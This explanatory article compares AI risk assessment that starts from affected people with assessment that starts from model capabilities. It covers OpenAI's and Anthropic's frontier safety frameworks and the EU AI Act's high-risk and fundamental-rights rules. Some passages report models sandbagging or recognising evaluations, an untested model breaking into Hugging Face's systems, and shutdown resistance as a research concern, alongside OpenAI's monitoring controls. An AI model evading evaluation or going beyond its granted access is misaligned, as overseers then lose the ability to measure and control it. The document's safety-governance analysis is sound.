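# AI risk assessment by affected parties or by model capabilities

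## Two starting points for an AI risk assessment

An AI risk assessment is an organised attempt to work out what harm an AI model or system could do, how likely and how bad that harm would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. AI companies carry out assessments before they release a new model, and public bodies, banks and hospitals do so before they let AI influence decisions about people. Methods vary widely, but most start with either the people the AI could affect or the model's capabilities.

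A capability-based assessment starts from what a model can do. Testers measure, for instance, how well it finds flaws in software or how much it helps with a dangerous pathogen, and the company acts when the model reaches a set level of ability. Most frontier safety frameworks, the policies that leading AI companies publish for managing severe risks from their most capable models, work this way. An impact-based assessment starts from the people or interests that a system could harm and works back to that system. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, human rights impact assessments and product safety law take this approach.

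The starting point matters because every later step inherits it. Nobody estimates the likelihood of a harm that never made it onto the list.

### What a risk assessment does

Most of the vocabulary of AI risk assessment comes from product safety and is older than modern AI. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a guide for people who write safety standards, *Safety aspects* (2014), which defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For example, a kettle of boiling water is a hazard, a scald is a harm, and the risk depends a good deal on who is nearby.

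That dependence is called exposure. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference page, defines exposure as the people, housing and other assets in a hazard's path, and vulnerability as whatever makes them more susceptible to it. ISO and IEC treat exposure as part of the probability of harm, along with whether a hazardous event occurs and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. For example, a flood plain where nobody lives is hazardous but poses almost no risk to life.

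The guide's procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the likely users, including vulnerable consumers, and others whom the product affects.
2. Identify the intended use and the misuse that one could reasonably foresee.
3. Identify each hazard over the product's life, from installation to disposal.
4. Estimate the risk to the affected group and judge whether it is tolerable.
5. If it is not, reduce the risk until it is.

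Assessors identify the affected people before the hazards. The last step strictly belongs to risk management, the wider process around an assessment. Assessors repeat the steps after each fix, because a measure that reduces one risk can create another.

Whether a risk is tolerable is a social judgement, and some industries have set numerical limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

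AI has no comparable figures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, explains in its *Issue Brief* on thresholds that aviation regulators have accident data and failure modes that engineers understand, while AI developers have little of either. So the companies measure a proxy, which stands in for the quantity they would like to know. Proxies are common in safety work. OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, notes that some regulators use the likelihood of a rule breach as a proxy for the likelihood of harm.

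A capability threshold is a described level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. It is a proxy for risk, which the Frontier Model Forum accepts and defends as a compromise. Ability is easier to measure than risk, and it is more closely tied to harm than the main alternative, the amount of computing power used in training. Computing power is itself a proxy for ability, and better algorithms keep weakening the link between the two. The Forum also concedes that a capability threshold alone can miss how people use a system after release. Ziosi and colleagues go further and judge such thresholds a poor fit for risks that do not show up in a model's performance, such as those to fundamental rights.

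Impact-based rules also rely on proxies. A legal list of high-risk uses is used in place of measurements of harm, most of which do not exist, and its drafters have to guess which uses will hurt people.

### Models, systems and agents

Companies mostly run capability tests on models, but people encounter systems. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched the academic and regulatory literature and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", many of them vague about the difference between the two. For today's neural networks, they propose defining a model as the trained parameters (the numbers a network learns) and the architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of the ChatGPT app, which is a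 system, and GPT-4, the model that powered it.

Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which this difference mattered. The court convicted the developers of an app, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because it found that system-level components had elicited the behaviour. A test of the model alone could easily have missed that behaviour.

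An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through its own sequence of actions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, mention creating files, acting on the web and delegating work to other agents, all with little or no human oversight. Agents differ from earlier generative AI because they act directly on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. An agent's bad action may therefore do damage without first passing through a person, as a chatbot's bad advice must. EU law has no separate category for agents. The European Commission treats a typical agent as an AI system that contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models both apply.

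### One model in two jobs

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model and sells access to it. A software firm uses it to build a coding assistant, and a city welfare office uses it to build a tool that flags doubtful housing support applications for investigation. Both products use the same model, so a test of the model's abilities gives the same result for both.

The two tools affect different people. The coding assistant's user is a programmer, who can read a suggestion, run it and throw it away. The benefits tool's user is a case handler, but the person with most at stake is the applicant, who never uses the system and may not know it exists. The applicant is an affected party, meaning someone whose life, rights, property or interests the system can change, whether or not they use it. The applicant and their children are also third parties, meaning affected parties who are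 not the developer, the user or the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to professional use, here the welfare office).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the model gets 2% of its answers wrong in both jobs. The programmer's tests catch most of the errors, which then take minutes to fix. The welfare office handles 50,000 applications a year, so it gets 1,000 wrong answers, and if half of those flag an honest applicant, 500 households wait for rent money while somebody investigates them. The error rate is the same in both jobs, but exposure, the severity of a mistake and the chance of catching it in time all differ. The example also fits the product-safety definition of harm poorly. A household that waits for support has suffered no injury or property damage, so regimes that protect rights need a broader definition.

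EU law treats the two products differently for roughly these reasons. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. Its Recital 58 explains that applicants typically depend on the benefits and are "in a vulnerable position in relation to the responsible authorities". In its worked examples, the European Commission counts a fraud-flagging tool as high-risk even though a human takes over after the flag, because the flag determines whose application faces scrutiny, delay or possible refusal.

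Other examples on the Commission's list involve finer distinctions, such as the one between two chatbots that could run on the same model. One answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular applicant's eligibility and is high-risk. The other only retrieves facts, such as the applicant's age, and falls under an exception for narrow tasks, as long as the handler reviews what it supplies.

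The coding assistant could still cause harm. Its affected parties include everyone who later relies on the software, and an attacker could use the same coding skill to attack strangers' computers. A capability test checks whether the model could be used this way. A welfare office, however carefully it studied its own applicants, would have no reason to check whether the model can write an exploit.

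The model's developer, by contrast, cannot easily identify the affected parties. Ziosi and colleagues cite a technical standard that tries to list the groups with a stake in self-driving cars, including drivers, pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. A car has a known purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not learn what its customers have built with it until afterwards.

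### Five questions for any regime

Regimes that share this vocabulary can still differ on five points.

1. What triggers an assessment? The trigger is the fact that makes an assessment or a safeguard compulsory. It could be a test score, a number of users, or a use such as deciding on benefits.

2. Who carries it out? The developer knows the model and the deployer knows the applicants, and neither has much reason to publicise bad news. An outside evaluator may have more independence but needs access.

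3. Whose harm counts? A regime may protect users, consumers, third parties or society as a whole. It may also set a minimum size. Five hundred late rent payments would not register in a regime that looks only for mass casualties.

4. How do assessors rate severity? They can count deaths or money, ask whether the damage is reversible, or weigh how deeply it cuts into a right. The baseline matters as well. Many AI companies look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, but Ziosi and colleagues found that they compare against different things: human performance, the company's own previous model, a competitor's model. If each release adds only a little to the last, total risk can climb without any single assessment showing it.

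5. What must follow? Some regimes are content with a written record. Others oblige somebody to add safeguards, delay a product or withhold it.

### Where the two approaches come from

Impact-based assessment is the older approach. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. The first edition of the ISO/IEC product-safety guide (1990) defined safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Some companies began to study their effects on human rights in the 2000s, and the UN Guiding Principles of 2011 gave that work a common basis. Someone assessing a dam, a toaster or a mine knows its purpose from the start and can usually identify the neighbours or customers it may affect.

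Dangerous-capability testing at AI companies took shape in 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, outside testers checked whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. In September, Anthropic published a policy that tied safeguards to levels of ability. Other developers followed, and governments and companies endorsed the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. The approach is appealing because a developer can test for an ability before the model has any users. If the developer plans to let people download the model, testing before release may be its last chance to decide against it.

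The two approaches can be combined. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international risk standards and recommended combining them. The frameworks had concrete triggers and tests made for frontier models, but seldom explained how to translate a test result into likelihood and severity. The standards provided a structure for doing this, but were abstract and slow to change. A developer could test a model's capabilities first and then identify the people they could put at risk, while a welfare office could start with its applicants and then ask which of the model's capabilities and failings could affect them.

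People disagree about which assessment should come first and which should be able to stop a release. Screening for capabilities first, and looking closely only at models above the threshold, would miss the benefits tool. Starting with uses could allow the release of an untested model that has a dangerous ability but no listed use. The two assessments also differ in how much they can stop. Meta's 2025 framework, one of the five in that comparison, tied its thresholds to a decision to stop development, withhold the model or release it, and that decision binds everyone who might have built on the model. A welfare office that finds its tool puts too many honest applicants under investigation can stop using it, but other cities can still buy the underlying model unless a law lets a regulator act on the office's findings.

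## Company frameworks built on capability thresholds

The leading AI companies set out their rules for withholding a model in frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in 2024. Each company wrote its own thresholds and has since revised them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, is the easiest to analyze because it includes the criteria for choosing which dangers to watch. It covers only severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The company has other measures for smaller harms. It says it set this bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

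### Choosing which dangers to track

OpenAI keeps a short list of abilities, called Tracked Categories, and measures them at every deployment that the framework covers. An ability joins the list if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
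3. Severe: the harm could reach the scale defined above.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

The three areas that currently qualify are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research, including work on the system itself.

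The welfare office's fraud-flagging tool would fail at least two of these criteria. The harm is not net new, since public bodies were putting honest applicants under suspicion with much simpler software well before 2021. It is also not severe in OpenAI's sense. If each of the 500 wrongly flagged households lost $1,000, the office would do $500,000 of damage a year, and it would take 200,000 such offices to reach even $100 billion.

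Under the second criterion, a plausible and grave danger can stay off the main list because nobody has a rigorous test for it. OpenAI keeps a separate list of Research Categories for abilities that do not yet meet the criteria, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, undermine safeguards, and carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. For these, the company mostly promises more study. The fifth criterion tends to screen out harms that build up slowly.

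The fourth criterion helps against risk that grows in small steps because its baseline stays at 2021 instead of resetting with each release.

### From threat model to release decision

OpenAI begins work on a tracked category with a threat model, which describes who could cause severe harm, how they could do it, and what currently stops them. In biology, one example is a novice with a basic technical background who wants to make a known pathogen but lacks the skill. If skill is the main obstacle, an AI model that supplies it raises the risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, reviews and approves these threat models.

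The next step is to describe the model capabilities that would make the threat much more serious. Version 2 has two levels. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools offered, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or uses connected equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without a human |
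| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

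The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also had Low and Medium levels. They had little practical effect, since every model was at least Low and OpenAI could release a Medium one. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, nonetheless defends them as a scale that helped people think about how far along a model was. With only two levels left, a model just below High and one far below it both get no label.

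Companies then run evaluations, which are tests that indicate whether a model has reached a level. OpenAI releases models often, so it wants tests that it can run often, and it occasionally checks them against slower, deeper studies. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model release in November, has one set of biology tests for the High level and another for Critical. A written threshold doesn't include a pass mark, so somebody has to decide which score on which test amounts to "meaningful" help for a novice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that the framework gives no details of the tests.

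A High rating brings safeguards with it, and these differ by category. All three require security controls, chiefly to keep the model from thieves. The biological and cyber categories also require protection against misuse before outsiders get access. For cybersecurity there is a further requirement if OpenAI's own staff use the model on a large scale: safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developer did not intend. On the history page of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) gives an idea of what misuse safeguards involve. Its 2024 plan had four layers:

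- checks on customers who want looser limits than usual
- classifiers, or automated filters, that read requests and answers as they pass
- slower monitoring afterwards, in which a cheap model scans conversations and refers suspicious ones to a better model
- a rapid response whenever somebody finds a new way round the filters

OpenAI considers the context of use once a model has crossed a capability threshold. The company then estimates how likely severe harm is in the planned deployment, with the safeguards in place. Its framework does not call for this estimate for models below the threshold.

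A Critical rating applies earlier, during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be good enough at that level, so its rule was to halt development until it had. A model with this rating can still be released once its safeguards are good enough. In September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

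OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on whether the protections are sufficient, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside experts and governments may contribute advice and evidence, but the framework gives them no veto.

### How the estimate can go wrong

OpenAI infers a model's risk from its abilities, and its abilities from test results. An error in either inference can leave a dangerous model without safeguards. Errors in the second inference are easier to study, and most of them are underestimates. A test can show that a model is able to do something, but it can hardly prove that the model is unable to, since a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore includes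 "full capability elicitation" among the elements that company policies share. This means trying to get the best performance out of a model so that the test does not underestimate it.

In practice, companies have fallen short of this. Reviewing the first year of its policy in October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and testers count the best. The omission can matter a lot, because an attacker who can check the results will keep trying. If a model solves a task one time in ten, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Anthropic judged at the time that the risk of substantially underestimating capabilities was low.

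Models keep improving between tests, so a company needs a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy had mentioned one that would allow for a sixfold increase in scale. According to the same review, the company's tests in one domain were not designed to establish this margin, and the company said its techniques could not predict it with confidence anyway. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days late, and it responded by lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but it also left more time for a model to cross a threshold between them.

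A newer difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, or even perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework sensibly calls for either a test that overcomes the problem or an assumption that the model is as capable as it plausibly could be. That assumption is only as good as the estimate of the model's highest plausible capability. According to the November system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated. For this reason, Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worried about sandbagging on the biology tests. He doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating in biology but could not confidently rule it out.

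In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any safeguard triggered by a capability threshold can fail this way. If the estimate is too low, the safeguard never switches on, and without monitoring the company is less likely to notice evidence that would correct the estimate.

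On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. Its models were by then approaching or reaching the critical levels imagined in the framework, which mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had already paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also required a new monitoring system for certain training runs and evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system uses about a fifth as much computing power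 as the work it monitors.

This monitoring applies when a model is at least as capable as Sol, a line of OpenAI models below Astra, and has access to tools, which help determine whom it can reach. OpenAI says the revised framework will better reflect the environments in which models operate, as well as their capabilities. If so, exposure will count for more in the framework.

The changes so far have been piecemeal. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, ideally in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged safeguards by stage. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). When staff begin to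 use a model, the company tests its alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. It adds protection against large-scale misuse when it releases the model externally. But OpenAI was still using the version 2 thresholds that month, and the system card of 17 November rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two categories.

### Anthropic's move from fixed levels to Risk Reports

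Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was originally more mechanical than OpenAI's framework. It matched capability thresholds to fixed packages of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When a model crossed certain thresholds, the company had to raise its safeguards to the ASL-3 standard for security, deployment, or both.

Capability thresholds work well as long as models fall clearly short of them. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for AI research, which an earlier version of its policy had described as the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. Anthropic decided that the model had not, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than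 Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on a yes-or-no answer.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets detailed goals for the company's safety work. In effect, the company adopted its workaround for one difficult threshold as its general method.

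A threshold test determines whether a model has an ability. In a Risk Report, the company has to argue how large the danger is, given how people use its models and how well the safeguards work. This is closer to what a product-safety engineer means by risk. Because a report covers all the deployed models, small increases from one release to the next should also show up in the total. But safeguards are harder to predict under this approach. Under the older policy, an outsider could work out in advance which safeguards a test result would lead to, whereas a Risk Report leaves more to the judgement of the company employees who write it.

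Anthropic's policy still has thresholds, but the table listing them is now headed "Capability or usage threshold" because one entry depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. That entry covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and trusts with sensitive assets, where even moderate abilities could be enough for serious sabotage. Two equally capable models could fall on different sides of this threshold because their owners use them for different jobs. This brings the threshold some way towards impact-based assessment, although the harm in question is still catastrophic.

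Even a threshold based purely on capabilities can be ambiguous. One of Anthropic's thresholds refers to AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and a model might double productivity long before it doubled the rate of progress. Version 3.1 of the policy, in April, specified progress in capabilities. It also clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it. This freedom is weaker than a commitment to halt development, which METR lists among the common elements of such policies.

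Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewer. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to better fit the underlying threat model.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has stayed closer to OpenAI's design. Its critical capability levels mark the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 also has a second set of thresholds, tracked capability levels. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such category, although OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*,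 a separate document on systemic risk, has risk tiers for it. The same capabilities could therefore cross a threshold at one company but not at another.

### The case for starting with capabilities

The best argument for these frameworks is that they can prompt safeguards before a harm occurs. An impact assessor can often learn from people whom similar systems have already hurt, but waiting for victims is unacceptable with a risk like an engineered pandemic, and the most extreme risks have no past cases to study. OpenAI says in a footnote to its framework that experience from earlier deployments is useful, but that a company may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened.

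A developer can also test a model for a capability in-house before release, without needing complaints or data on who is exposed to the hazard.

Perhaps the most important advantage of capability thresholds is that assessors don't have to predict how people will use the model. If a model cannot give meaningful help with a pathogen, it cannot do so through a tutoring app or a welfare tool, so one good test covers every product built on it. An assessor who started from uses would have to repeat the work for each product, and would miss a terrorist who hid or lied about the intended use.

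A finding that a model is below a capability threshold holds only if the testers gave the model at least as much help as later users will. A customer may connect the model to a search engine, a code interpreter or laboratory equipment, or train it further on specialist data. OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber ability accounts for some of this help because it refers to a model with tools.

### What the thresholds leave out

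The Frontier Model Forum concedes that thresholds can miss how people use a model after release. This weakness affects even the risks the companies chose to cover. Two models with the same cyber skills pose different dangers if one has ten vetted customers and the other has a hundred million anonymous ones. The weakness is much greater for everyday harms. The welfare tool hurts people by making mistakes, and a 2% error rate triggers no threshold in these frameworks.

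*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an outside assessment, compared the frameworks with risk management in older industries and scored twelve companies on 65 criteria. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. No company earned half of the available marks. Almost all failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, to specify the capability level at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for risks nobody had yet thought of.

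The low marks are partly due to strict criteria, which come from industries with decades of accident records. The study also graded documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents suggest. It was published in December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's changes the following summer. Still, the missing risk tolerances are a serious weakness in frameworks that use capabilities as a proxy for risk. Unless a company states how much risk it will accept, nobody outside it can check whether a capability threshold is in the right place.

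### The five questions

1. What triggers an assessment? Companies test at set intervals or before major releases, and a judgement that a model has reached a level of ability, or may have, triggers the safeguards. Anthropic's usage threshold and OpenAI's monitoring rule for models with tools add facts about how people use the model.

2. Who carries it out? The developer does, and its own leaders decide what to do about the result. Outside reviewers have a growing role at Anthropic, but the frameworks do not give them the final decision.

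3. Whose harm counts? Anyone's, provided that the harm is large enough. Third parties are in fact the main concern, because most victims of an engineered pathogen would never have used the model. But they figure as a number of casualties. The frameworks do not require a developer to identify particular groups or consult them.

4. How do assessors rate severity? OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and dollars, and considers whether anyone could repair the damage. It does not weigh how deeply a harm cuts into a right.

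5. What must follow? The developer must add safeguards, and at OpenAI's Critical level it must stop development until it has defined adequate ones. These are strong measures, and they can take effect before a model has a single customer. They also rest on policies that the developer wrote and can rewrite.

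## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules

Under the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, the duties attached to an AI system depend mainly on its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider (the party that develops or markets the system) describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A welfare office's tool and a coding assistant therefore face different duties even if they share a model. Separate rules for general-purpose models take capabilities into account.

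The high-risk duties are law but do not apply yet. The earliest of them start in December 2027, after a postponement in July 2026.

### Sorting systems by use

The EU AI Act bans selling or using AI systems for certain practices. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) gives examples from the original list, which took effect in February 2025: manipulating or exploiting people, social scoring, and inferring emotions at work or in education.

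A system can count as high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as some medical devices, or because its intended purpose appears in Annex III. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The entries are narrow. They cover systems for pricing life insurance but not car insurance. They also cover a bank's credit-scoring system and a welfare office's fraud-flagging tool, but not a bank's system for detecting financial fraud.

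Even a listed use can escape. Under Article 6(3), a system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and does only one of these limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- spotting departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing a person's judgement
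- preparing for an assessment that somebody else will make

The exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of a person from their data, so a credit-scoring system cannot qualify. For other systems, the provider decides whether its own system is exempt. It must enter the system in a public EU database and, before selling it, document its reasoning. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), a commentary by a civil society organisation, calls this exemption "possibly the biggest loophole in the AI Act".

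### What the provider must assess

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It then estimates those risks under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a bank using a score designed for small loans to decide on mortgages. It updates the assessment with what it learns from monitoring the system after sale, and takes measures to reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

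The Act's procedure for high-risk systems is close to the product-safety procedure of ISO and IEC, but it also covers fundamental rights. It can therefore include harms such as a household having to wait for rent money after being wrongly flagged for fraud.

Under Article 9, the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it set beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. These measure how well the system does its job, so they could catch a 2% error rate, unlike the AI companies' thresholds. But the provider chooses the figure, and the Act does not define an acceptable risk. A European standard should eventually help. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a draft on AI risk management that covers fundamental rights and the needs of vulnerable people.

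The provider must address only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It cannot control how a particular bank sets its cut-off score or trains its loan officers.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, in all Annex III areas except critical infrastructure. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that doesn't provide public services has no such duty when it screens job applicants with AI, even though recruitment is on the high-risk list.

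Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system for consumer loans. Before first use, it has to cover the six elements of Article 27(1):

1. The process in which it will use the system. The bank approves high scores automatically, refuses low ones and sends those in between to a loan officer. This has to fit the provider's intended purpose.
2. The period and frequency of use. The bank plans to score every application for three years, and to rescore its credit card customers annually. The rescoring brings in people who have not applied for anything.
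3. The categories of people and groups likely to be affected.
4. The specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed about the system.
5. Human oversight, following the provider's instructions. The bank should describe who reviews a score and whether they can overrule it. A loan officer with two minutes per file will not overrule many.
6. What happens if a risk materialises, including internal governance and complaints. The bank names a manager who can suspend the system, and explains how a refused applicant can get a fresh decision.

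Most of the work lies in elements 3 and 4. The bank's answers might begin like this:

| People affected | Possible harm | Right at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Young adults and recent migrants with short credit histories | The system refuses them for lack of data | Non-discrimination |
| Women returning from parental leave | A gap in earnings lowers their score | Equality between women and men |
| All applicants and rescored customers | Outdated or irrelevant data lowers their score | Protection of personal data |
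| Refused applicants | They cannot find out why, or contest the result | Effective remedy |
| Applicants' partners and children | The household cannot pay for a move or an urgent repair | Respect for family life and the home |

An average can hide the first of these harms. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60,000 applicants a year would repay a loan, 50,000 of them with long credit histories and 10,000 with short ones. The system wrongly refuses 2% of those with long histories, or 1,000 people, and 14% of those with short histories, or 1,400 people. The overall rate of wrong refusals is 4%, which may look tolerable, but people with short histories are seven times as likely to be wrongly refused. The bank could not calculate these rates from its own records, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It would need outside data, or would have to lend to a random sample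 of people it would normally refuse.

Article 27 has no scale for rating such harms. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) proposed a method in advice for EU-funded researchers, but this advice is not official guidance on the article. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that assessors rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, and do not average across rights. Under this method, the bank could not offset a high risk of discrimination with excellent data security.

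The bank must notify the market surveillance authority, normally its national financial supervisor, of the results and submit the completed template. Under Article 27, the bank does not have to wait for approval. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but it must update the information when circumstances change.

The bank will probably also owe a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU data protection law requires for risky processing of personal data. The bank may now cross-refer to the DPIA in the FRIA or copy relevant parts into it. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the two in a 64-page form with a shared description of the project. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, accepts reusing the DPIA where it covers the same ground, but warns that deployers could use this to skip the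 rest of the FRIA. ECNL, which joined that paper, is less concerned in its own commentary and had recommended cross-references. The risk seems real for the bank. A DPIA would cover where the data comes from and who can see it, but could easily omit how the cut-off score affects people with short credit histories, because the bank may regard that as lending policy.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

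The high-risk duties for Annex III uses, including the FRIA, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028.

The template that deployers must use for a FRIA is still a draft. On 16 November 2026, the European Commission invited comments on it until 15 January 2027 and asked for deployers willing to try it on their own systems (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The template follows the structure of Article 27(1), and the Commission plans to turn the final version into an online tool.

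The Commission proposed the delay because technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more expensive than expected. In February 2026, six months before the original deadline, the draft risk management standard had still not reached public enquiry. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment of its proposal because it considered the amendments technical.

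EDRi and ECNL reject that description. They object that the Commission prepared the proposal in meetings mainly with industry, and that the delay lets high-risk systems affect people for longer without the Act's safeguards. EDRi argues that the Commission should have supplied the missing standards and guidance instead of proposing a delay.

They also object to the grace period. A system on the market before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, so providers have a reason to sell early. If the bank chose such a system, it might never have to carry out a FRIA for it. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The original Act had a grace period too, but the Omnibus moved the cut-off 16 months later and made clear that further units of an existing model also qualify. Late standards are a good reason to delay the duties, but a much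 weaker one to exempt everything sold in the meantime.

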